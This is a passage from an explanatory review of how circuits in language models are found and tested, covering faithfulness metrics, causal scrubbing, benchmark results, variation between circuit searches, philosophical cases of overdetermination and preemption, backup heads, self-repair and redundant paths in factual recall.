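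On their second measure, the published indirect object circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, while the published circuit for Python documentation did so only 34% of the time.

### Testing what each part does

Researchers usually present a circuit with an explanation of what each part does, but the faithfulness score doesn't test this explanation. The components inside the circuit still run on the original prompt, so their labels don't affect the score.

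Causal scrubbing, introduced by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research in 2022, tests the labels too. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with randomly chosen ones that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, the researcher can replace its activation for one even number with its activation for another and expect the same output. The researcher replaces activations both inside and outside the circuit.

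Suppose someone claims that an MLP layer outputs the mother tongue of the person in the prompt. Replacing its output for Merkel with its output for another native German speaker, such as the politician Oskar Lafontaine, should then leave the model's answer unchanged. If the layer actually responds to German-looking surnames, the swap should weaken the answer "German", because Lafontaine's surname looks French, and the hypothesis fails. An ordinary faithfulness test would not detect this error because it leaves the layer's output for Merkel in place.

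Causal scrubbing is very demanding. It treats every path from input to output separately, so a component can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left the method out of their experiments. Path patching is a simpler method derived from causal scrubbing. It tests only whether a path matters and doesn't require an explanation of each component.

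A hypothesis can also pass because it is weak. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the MLP layer's output depends on exactly who the person is. The researcher may then replace Merkel's activation only with another activation for Merkel, so the test is easy to pass. Passing means more when the hypothesis treats more information as irrelevant to a component, because the researcher may then use more replacements.

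### Scoring across many sizes

A single faithfulness score also depends on how large the researcher allows the circuit to be. Mueller and colleagues therefore use each search method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. A method scores better if it reaches the same faithfulness with fewer connections, so the score also accounts for minimality.

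The curve gives two scores. The area under it is larger when a method finds components that help the model do the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so lower is better. A circuit that outperforms the model is penalised on this second score because it has left out components that reduce the model's performance. Earlier studies often used "faithfulness" for both aims.

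The benchmark separates good methods from bad ones. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75 from the model's behaviour, while circuits found by attribution patching had a distance of 0.03. Attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above all others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Attribution patching scored 0.73 with counterfactual prompts and 0.78 with mean ablation, although the mean-ablation version had done far worse on GPT-2, with a distance of 0.28. The version with averaged gradients that did best overall scored 0.71. A close variant that was nearly as good at reproducing behaviour scored highest, at 0.81. One small model isn't conclusive, but the method that reproduced behaviour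 best overall wasn't the best at finding the connections known to produce it.

The benchmark scores all methods on the same counterfactual prompts, so their scores are comparable. This kind of ablation may still not be the right one, and using it for scoring favours methods that also search with counterfactual prompts, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

### Several tests in place of one

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a different approach. Their software library, CircuitKIT, reports six results for each circuit:

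1. **Patching:** how much of the behaviour remains when the connections outside the circuit carry activations from the counterfactual prompt.
2. **Ablation:** how much remains when zeros or averages replace the components outside the circuit.
3. **Stability:** how similar the circuits are when the search uses different samples of prompts.
4. **Robustness:** whether the patching score survives paraphrases, irrelevant sentences and other substitutions.
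5. **Baselines:** whether the circuit does better than random circuits of the same size.
6. **Generalisation:** whether it also works on a related task.

Patching and ablation scores can differ greatly. The developers ran the same search on six models and two tasks. All 12 circuits scored at least 0.91 for patching, but their scores under zero ablation ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. In a separate test, a circuit of individual neurons in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.89 for patching and −0.35 for ablation, meaning that the circuit by itself did worse than the full model does on the counterfactual prompt.

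The high patching scores are less impressive than they look because the circuits are large. The one for the indirect object task in Llama 3.2 1B kept 371 of the model's 528 components (70%). In Gemma-2-2B, the indirect object circuit had a perfect patching score but did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. A researcher who reported patching alone would have missed this. When the six results disagree, Seth and colleagues leave the user to decide which one to believe.

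### Models trained to have small circuits

Simpler circuits might be easier to verify. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They used 20 test tasks, each with two possible completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else in the model was replaced with averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and nine connections.

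Gao and colleagues averaged over all the training text instead of over prompts for the same task. This removes more information, because what all prompts for one task share can still differ from the average over ordinary code. The circuit therefore has to supply more of the task itself. However, the circuits perform well partly because the algorithm selected them for performance. A more informative result is that ablating only the circuit, and leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

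Researchers have also used a circuit to predict new mistakes. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error, as expected from the circuit. A faithfulness score measured on familiar prompts can't provide such evidence.

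Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. The approach is also far from practical for large models, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

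## Would other prompts or another search yield a different circuit?

Even if a circuit for people's native languages reproduces the model's answers under every ablation, different prompts, counterfactuals or search algorithms might have led to another circuit with an equally good score. Four studies from 2026 tested how often this happens. None of them used factual recall, so their results apply to the Merkel prompt only by analogy, some more closely than others.

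### How an algorithm finds a circuit

Most automated searches give every connection in the model a score on every prompt. The score is usually an attribution patching estimate of how much the answer would change if the connection carried its value from the counterfactual prompt. The algorithm then averages each connection's scores over all $n$ prompts:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

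Here $e$ is a connection and $x_i$ is a clean prompt paired with its counterfactual. The algorithm ranks the connections by the absolute value of their average score. It then keeps the fewest top-ranked connections needed to reach a set level of faithfulness, often 80%, on prompts it didn't use for scoring. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure always returns a single circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently.

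The averaging can hide such differences. The following scores are invented, and assume equal numbers of prompts about famous and obscure people:

| Connection | Famous people | Obscure people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The circuit includes both A and B, although the model never needs both for the same person, but it leaves out C, which matters for everyone.

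ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes unimportant connections one by one, as Yao and colleagues did in their search. Other algorithms learn an on/off switch for every connection, much as a model learns its weights.

The circuit depends on the counterfactual prompts as much as the clean ones, because a connection that carries the same value on both prompts gets a score of zero. The Merkel prompt could therefore yield three different circuits, depending on whether the counterfactual is about Gates, Steven Spielberg or where Merkel was born. All three could be right, because each would explain a different contrast with the Merkel prompt.

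### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Rai and colleagues first examined what happens when the prompts deliberately mix two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt states which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each containing the top 5% of connections:

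| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits fail on each other's prompts, while the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. At 5% of this model's connections, or roughly 50,000, these circuits are easily large enough to contain two.

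Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of words, and tested circuits on other versions of the same task. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 43 pairs, both circuits also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. But 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. For completing repeated sequences, both circuits worked on the other version in all nine pairs.

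If only one of the two circuits transfers, the reason may be that its version of the task needs everything the other does and something more. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, found this one-way transfer in models trained on protein sequences. The circuit for completing repeated segments with mutations also handled exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats didn't fully handle mutated ones.

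The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms. However, when Rai and colleagues decided which losses counted as failures, they accounted for variation between test prompts but not for how much a circuit changes when the search uses new prompts from the same version. Such changes could explain some of the losses.

To address this, they group the prompts before searching. They record which connections score highly on each prompt, cluster the prompts by these records, and then search for a circuit in each group. Without labels, the clustering algorithm separated the tasks perfectly in all three mixtures they tried. It also mostly separated the versions in the seven pairs without transfer. The resulting circuits showed a clear division between versions in four of those pairs, while random groups showed one in two. For the remaining pairs, clustering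 was not consistently better than random grouping.

Rai and colleagues cite *Summing Up The Facts*, by Chughtai and colleagues, as evidence that models use several mechanisms for factual recall. But those mechanisms add up on the *same* prompt, so a single circuit could properly include them all. The results of Saynova and colleagues are a closer parallel, because recalled and guessed answers gave different causal traces. Clustering might separate the two kinds of prompt without a researcher labeling them first.

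### Rewording the prompt

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a circuit separately for each prompt. They used GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: verb agreement, the indirect object task and completing a range of years. Prompts with the same template had similar circuits, but prompts with different templates often did not. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

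Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Training models with few nonzero weights doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks.

Most of this evidence concerns which connections the circuits contain, and circuits with different connections may still compute the same thing. But Wu and colleagues report one case in which a circuit had the wrong effect on another prompt. When they patched it to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular ones instead.

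There is some reason to expect the broad stages of factual recall to stay the same when a prompt is reworded. Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject, whichever came first in the prompt. But this doesn't show that the same individual connections carry that information in both orderings.

### Different connections, same behaviour

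In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections do different things. In their main task, a model sees a sequence of random words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to copy the word that came next. They built prompts from four bands of word frequency, plus a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions, with fresh prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

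Repeating the search was enough to change the result. Overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 38.5% for circuits from the same band and 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, which might suggest that models copy rare and common words in different ways.

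Tests of behaviour didn't support this. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others, so the added connections helped almost equally across bands. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuits. Swapping internal states between bands also worked about as well as swapping them within a band. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

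The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. On a second task, verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words weren't systematically larger, and the pattern reversed in four of the five models.

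The comparison also depends on whether the evaluation tests individual connections or whole components. Some evaluations leave all of an attention head's outgoing connections intact if the circuit includes even one of them, so they cannot distinguish circuits that have the same components but different connections. For the shared core in the copying task, leaving these extra connections intact raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest.

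To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer by one of two rules, depending on a marker at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other was to give the memorised answer for the queried item and ignore the rest of the prompt. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

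This experiment comes closest to factual recall of any in the four studies because the model has to look up stored pairs. It suggests that a search can distinguish recall from copying if the researcher separates the two kinds of prompt. But these models had only four layers and learned nothing except the two rules.

### The same connection at two positions

Many searches keep or remove each connection at all token positions at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. If two frequency bands use the same connection at different positions, a circuit from either band keeps it at both. The circuit may then work on the other band's prompts even though the model uses the connection at a different position there. For shared connections, the distribution of scores over positions differed slightly more between bands than between repeated searches.

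The problem is probably worse for facts. At "Merkel", an MLP layer may look up what the model has stored about her, while at "is" the same layer may raise the scores of languages in general. A circuit that ignores position includes the layer only once and doesn't show its two roles. If the layer helps the answer at one position and hurts it at the other, the effects may cancel, and the search may discard a connection that matters at both positions.

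Position-aware discovery fixes this by scoring each connection separately at each position. It requires more computation, and the positions have to correspond across prompts. Since names vary in length, a researcher can define positions by their role, such as "last token of the subject". The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for the indirect object task specifies positions. The graph that Yao and colleagues searched has only one node per MLP layer, so it can't distinguish what a layer does at "Merkel" from what it does at "is".

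### Another search on the same kind of prompt

Even when the template stays the same, a new sample of prompts can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They found that part of the variation came from the scoring method. The common integrated-gradients method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change in the activation during that step:

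$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k) \cdot \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of the $K$ steps, $a^k$ is the activation at that point, and $M$ is the score. Suppose there are two steps, and an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first and then stays there. If the gradient is 10 at the first step and 0 at the second, the common method gives 5 and the new one gives 10. The new method is closer to the real effect because the activation changed only while the gradient was 10. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the new method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the common method's did.

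Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task. Their algorithm learns a switch for each of the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. For the indirect object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each favored the right name on every prompt when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

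Twenty circuits found in this way shared just 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core. But those 11 connections alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time, so the shared part matters even though it is small.

They then narrowed the 11 connections down to three, which still gave the correct answer 86.7% of the time. When they prohibited all three, the algorithm found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% for the whole task. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each group separately, it found good circuits without these connections. The three connections therefore seem necessary only if one circuit has to handle both orders.

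Two features of the test make it easier for such different circuits to pass. The circuit only has to prefer one name to another, and all ablated connections carry zeros. Chen and colleagues' other experiments suggest that both matter:

- With a different algorithm, they compared circuits trained only to give the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% in the first case and 34% in the second.
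- They also ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it went through the attention heads of each layer. Under zero ablation, all the resulting circuits had 4% of their combined connections in common. When the ablated connections carried activations from another prompt, the figure was 29%.

Chen and colleagues believe that the different circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but they tested the circuits with the rest of the model switched off. An algorithm that can set 32,500 switches may put together a circuit that can do the task but the full model doesn't rely on. For facts, there may be fewer possible circuits, because one that gives the right answer for hundreds of people has to include the parts that store information about them. How many remain depends on how widely the model spreads that information.

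### One mechanism, or too little evidence?

Two different circuits may describe the same mechanism, in which case it matters little which one the search returns. The difference may also mean that the tests are too weak to identify the mechanism, so any single circuit is still only a candidate.

In a very small network, researchers can list every possible circuit and count how many pass a test. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks trained on logical functions. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, one network could contain several error-free circuits, each with several valid interpretations, and the numbers grew dramatically with network size. Nobody could list every circuit in GPT-2, because the number of possible subsets of its connections has nearly 10,000 digits.

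An invented network with four components shows how each test reduces the number of candidates. The table gives each component's contribution to the logit difference between "German" and "English":

| Component | Merkel | Gates | Spielberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Responds to German-sounding surnames | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Raises all languages equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
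| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full network correctly prefers "German" for Merkel and "English" for the other two. Each component can be in or out of a circuit, so there are 16 possible circuits. If ablated components contribute nothing, adding one requirement at a time leaves this many:

| Requirement | Circuits left |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Right preference for Merkel and Gates | 12 |
| Right preference for Spielberg too | 8 |
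| Same logit differences as the full network | 4 |
| A language ranked above all other words | 2 |
| No unnecessary component | 1 |

A study that tested only Merkel and Gates could report a circuit that responds only to surnames. Adding Spielberg rules out that circuit, and the later requirements rule out circuits that choose correctly between the two languages but differ from the network in other ways. In real models, several circuits may remain even after all the requirements are applied. The same four components could also be connected in different ways, which would add more candidates.

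Circuits probably describe the same mechanism if they work on each other's prompts, if the connections they share account for nearly all of their effect, and if swapping internal states between prompts doesn't change the answer. The copying experiments largely meet these conditions. The mechanism remains unidentified if circuits pass equally strict tests but share no essential part and predict different behaviour on new prompts. If neither circuit works on the other's prompts, the model may use different mechanisms for different prompts, as in the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found.

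For native languages, a researcher could run two searches with different groups of people, test each circuit on the group used to find the other, and then try both on people like Spielberg. If one circuit outputs "English" and the other "German", the one that differs from the full model is wrong. If both match the full model for every new person, they may well describe the same recall process, but the researcher still can't say that recall depends on a connection that only one circuit contains.

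## Which causes do single interventions miss?

If two circuits with few shared connections both give the right answer, the model may have two ways of reaching it. Experiments that change one component at a time work poorly in this case. Mueller explains why with three examples that philosophers use to test theories of causation.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other. In such cases of overdetermination, the effect depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither caused it.

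In the second example, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without it. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that if two people throw rocks at a target at the same time, and either rock alone would break it, each throw is a cause of the breaking. Knowing about one rock is enough to predict that the target will break and explain why it did, and we would blame either thrower. A simple counterfactual test implies instead that only the two throws together are a cause. Similarly, if two attention heads in a language model are each enough to make it output "German", ablating them one at a time could leave both out of the circuit.

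Schaffer also discusses Bunzl's reply that overdetermination is impossible, because each rock affects exactly how the target shatters. Schaffer objects that, by this standard, a hound baying in the distance would be a cause of a murder, since the sound slightly affects how the murder happens. Circuit researchers face the same problem when they decide how much a component must change the score to count as a cause. If any change counts, nearly every component is a cause, but a high threshold can exclude components that contribute jointly.

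Overdetermination also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose two components each add 3 to the logit difference between "German" and "English", and everything else subtracts 1, for a total of 5. Removing either component lowers the difference to 2, so the model still answers "German". Removing both lowers it to −1, and the answer changes to "English". The answer is overdetermined but the logit difference isn't, so removing one component at a time shows its effect only if the researcher measures the logit difference.

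### What each intervention detects

The logit difference can't reveal redundant components if their combined effect has reached a ceiling. Let the output be

$$y = \min(1, a + b)$$

where *a* and *b* are the activations of two components. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. On the clean prompt they add up to 2, but the output stops at 1, so either component could disappear without any effect.

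For preemption, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a similar toy model:

$$y = a + b, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *u* is the input, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Component *a* normally copies *u*, and *b* remains at zero unless something interferes with *a*. The table shows the output of both models when a researcher copies counterfactual values into the clean run (noising) or clean values into the counterfactual run (denoising):

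| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no change | 1 | 1 |
| Noise *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Noise *b* | 1 | 1 |
| Noise both | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise *b* | 1 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time detects nothing in either model. Noising both shows that the pair matters, but it would give the same result if the output needed both components. Denoising detects both causes under overdetermination, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out for components that can replace each other. It does not detect the backup in the preemption model, because *b* is zero on the clean prompt too, so there is nothing to copy. To find the backup, the researcher has to test *b* while keeping *a* ablated.

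In a case of preemption, ordinary ablation misses both causes if the backup completely replaces the first, as it does with *a* in the toy model. Mueller writes that ablation would discover the first cause and miss only the backup, but that is true only if the backup is imperfect.

Gradient-based estimates miss the same causes. At *a* = *b* = 1, a small change in either input has no effect on min(1, *a* + *b*), so the gradient is zero and attribution patching scores both components zero. At *a* = *b* = 0, the gradient is 1, and attribution patching correctly estimates the exact effect of restoring either component.

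An algorithm that permanently deletes components one by one does slightly better. It deletes *a*, because doing so changes nothing, and then has to keep *b*. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern for "OR gates", its term for alternatives that each suffice. The circuit then contains whichever alternative the algorithm reached last, which may be one reason why changing the order in which ACDC went through the attention heads changed the circuit in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

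### The hiker and the boulder

In Mueller's third example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, meaning it doesn't always pass along a chain of causes.

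The same can happen inside a model. Suppose that, without components A and B, the logits for "German" and "English" are 4 and 3. Component A wrongly adds 2 to "English", and component B responds by subtracting 2. Removing B raises "English" to 5 and changes the answer from "German" to "English", so the answer depends on B. B's output depends on A, but removing A doesn't change the answer, because B then subtracts nothing.

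Real models seem to contain many such pairs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on circuits.

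An arrow in a circuit diagram is therefore a claim only about the two components it connects. Arrows from A to B and from B to the answer don't show that A affects the answer. Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that guarantee it does, for example that every path from A to the answer runs through B and that A can produce every value B can take. Every path may run through the whole residual stream at one layer, but this is rarely true of a single neuron or attention head.

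Researchers who keep only the components that change the answer would miss how the model builds its intermediate results. Mueller shows this with a circuit that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. One feature in the circuit, which promotes the next item in a sequence, had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search, scoring components by their effect on this feature's activation instead of on the final logits. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. It also contained less useful parts, such as features for numbers inside citations.

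The equivalent for the Merkel prompt would be to choose a feature for her language at the last token of her name and search for what activates it. This search could reveal steps that have little measurable effect on the final answer. But repeating it for every feature would soon produce a graph too large to understand.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across preemption while checking their indirect object circuit. When they ablated all three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with the name movers still ablated and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect. Four of these "backup name movers" had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others attended to the names in different ways.

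Eight of the 26 heads in the published circuit are backup heads, but a faithfulness test would not have shown that they were missing. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the published circuit was off by 0.46.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in factual recall, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. At the last position of each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the drop in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the lost contribution. It should have been at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

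When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They found it in a model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout therefore can't fully explain backups, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it causes them.

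The 70% measures how much of the ablated layer's contribution to the logit is offset by changes in later layers, not how often a backup retrieved the fact or how much of the answer it supplied. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the logit for "German", and an MLP layer that depends on its output subtracts 7. Ablating the attention layer removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 3. This counts as 70% repair, although no other component has promoted "German". At layer 23, almost all of the compensation was of this kind. Only the increased contribution of later attention layers resembles Billy's rock. Even that may not be a second retrieval of the fact, because the score has no foil, so a layer that raised all languages equally would also appear to repair the answer.

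Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that some repair comes from the normalisation of the final vector rather than from any component. Removing a head whose output aligns with that of the rest of the model makes this vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this made up for roughly 30% of its direct contribution on average. They recommend holding the divisor fixed during ablations, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the vector most.

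In experiments on ordinary text with several model families, many attention heads in later layers showed some self-repair when removed one at a time, meaning that other parts of the model compensated for the loss. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some backups still seem to be real. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the internal state that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names too. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. If so, this is what philosophers call preemption. But previous-token heads and induction heads, which help models continue repeated text, didn't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't cover every head.

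### A second path from Merkel to German

Redundancy may also occur earlier in recall, when the model processes the subject's name. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process the name before the model can answer. Their example pairs the Merkel prompt with a counterfactual prompt that names Bill Gates. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

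The first operation, called *lock*, copies the internal state of the name at one layer into all later layers, so the name receives no further processing. The earliest layer at which the name could be locked with the model still answering "German" was, on average, 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

The second operation, *isolate*, lets only selected layers process Merkel's name. The first selected layer receives the name's initial vectors, and each later one receives the output of the previous selected layer. The skipped layers in between receive activations from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

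The search starts from the initial vectors and jumps to the highest layer that still allows the right answer, then repeats from that layer. In the paper's illustration, jumping to layer 5 makes the model wrongly answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 keeps the right answer, and the next jump reaches layer 8. The search aims to find a minimal path, from which no layer can be removed without losing the right answer.

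The paths had a mean length of 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The initial vectors count as one step, so the average path contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. In Llama, 33.1% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. Retrieving a typical fact therefore depends on several layers, which are not always adjacent.

Hochman and colleagues then searched again without requiring the path to end by the layer they had found with *lock*. This produced a different path in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer and ended much later. They also tested whether the activations from the Gates run affected the result, by giving the skipped layers the latest state from the path instead:

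| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First path, mean length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First path, mean final layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Alternative path, mean length | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Alternative path, mean final layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path without Gates activations, mean length | 8.99 | 10.69 |
| Alternative path without Gates activations, mean final layer | 17.73 | 20.87 |

Without the Gates activations, the alternative paths needed about the same number of steps but ended three to four layers later. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about Gates makes the model compute Merkel's language in an earlier layer. The layer where an alternative path ends therefore depends partly on the experiment, and it would be a mistake to report it as the layer where the model stores a second copy of the fact.

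In about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also join the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. Their greedy search makes the biggest possible jump at each step and never goes back, so it probably misses other paths. They regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy.

The figures may also overstate how redundant recall is. A path counts as an alternative if it differs from the first one at all, so the two may share layers. The test also uses only the model's top answer, which can be overdetermined even if every layer measurably contributes to the logit difference. Finally, the two paths may not retrieve the same thing. One could look up Merkel while the other produces a guess based on her surname, and a comparison with Gates wouldn't distinguish them.

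The main doubt is whether the model uses the alternative paths at all. *Isolate* can feed the initial vectors of a name directly into a layer that normally receives them only after much processing. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers may play no part in retrieval during an ordinary run, and that the paths may be useless remnants of training. This is a case of overdetermination if the later layers retrieve the fact again in an ordinary run, and of preemption if they retrieve it only when the early layers fail. Researchers could check whether the later layers write information about Merkel's language in an ordinary run, and whether they write more of it after an ablation in the early layers.

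Another experiment shows why the name's final state is hard to treat as a bottleneck. Hochman and colleagues inserted the state from the end of the first path into all later layers, but used activations from the Gates run in the earlier layers. Llama then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56.05%. In those cases, the model must have passed information from the name to later words in the prompt before the path was complete.

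### Ablating more than one component

Testing every combination of components would find all the causes that single interventions miss, but this is impossible. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing only the pairs on 100 prompts would take more than a million runs, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups in total.

Testing only some combinations of heads can make a circuit look more complete than it is. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups or whole classes of heads from both their circuit and the full model, the two had similar logit differences. But when they chose the heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit was therefore still missing something important, even though it included eight backup heads.

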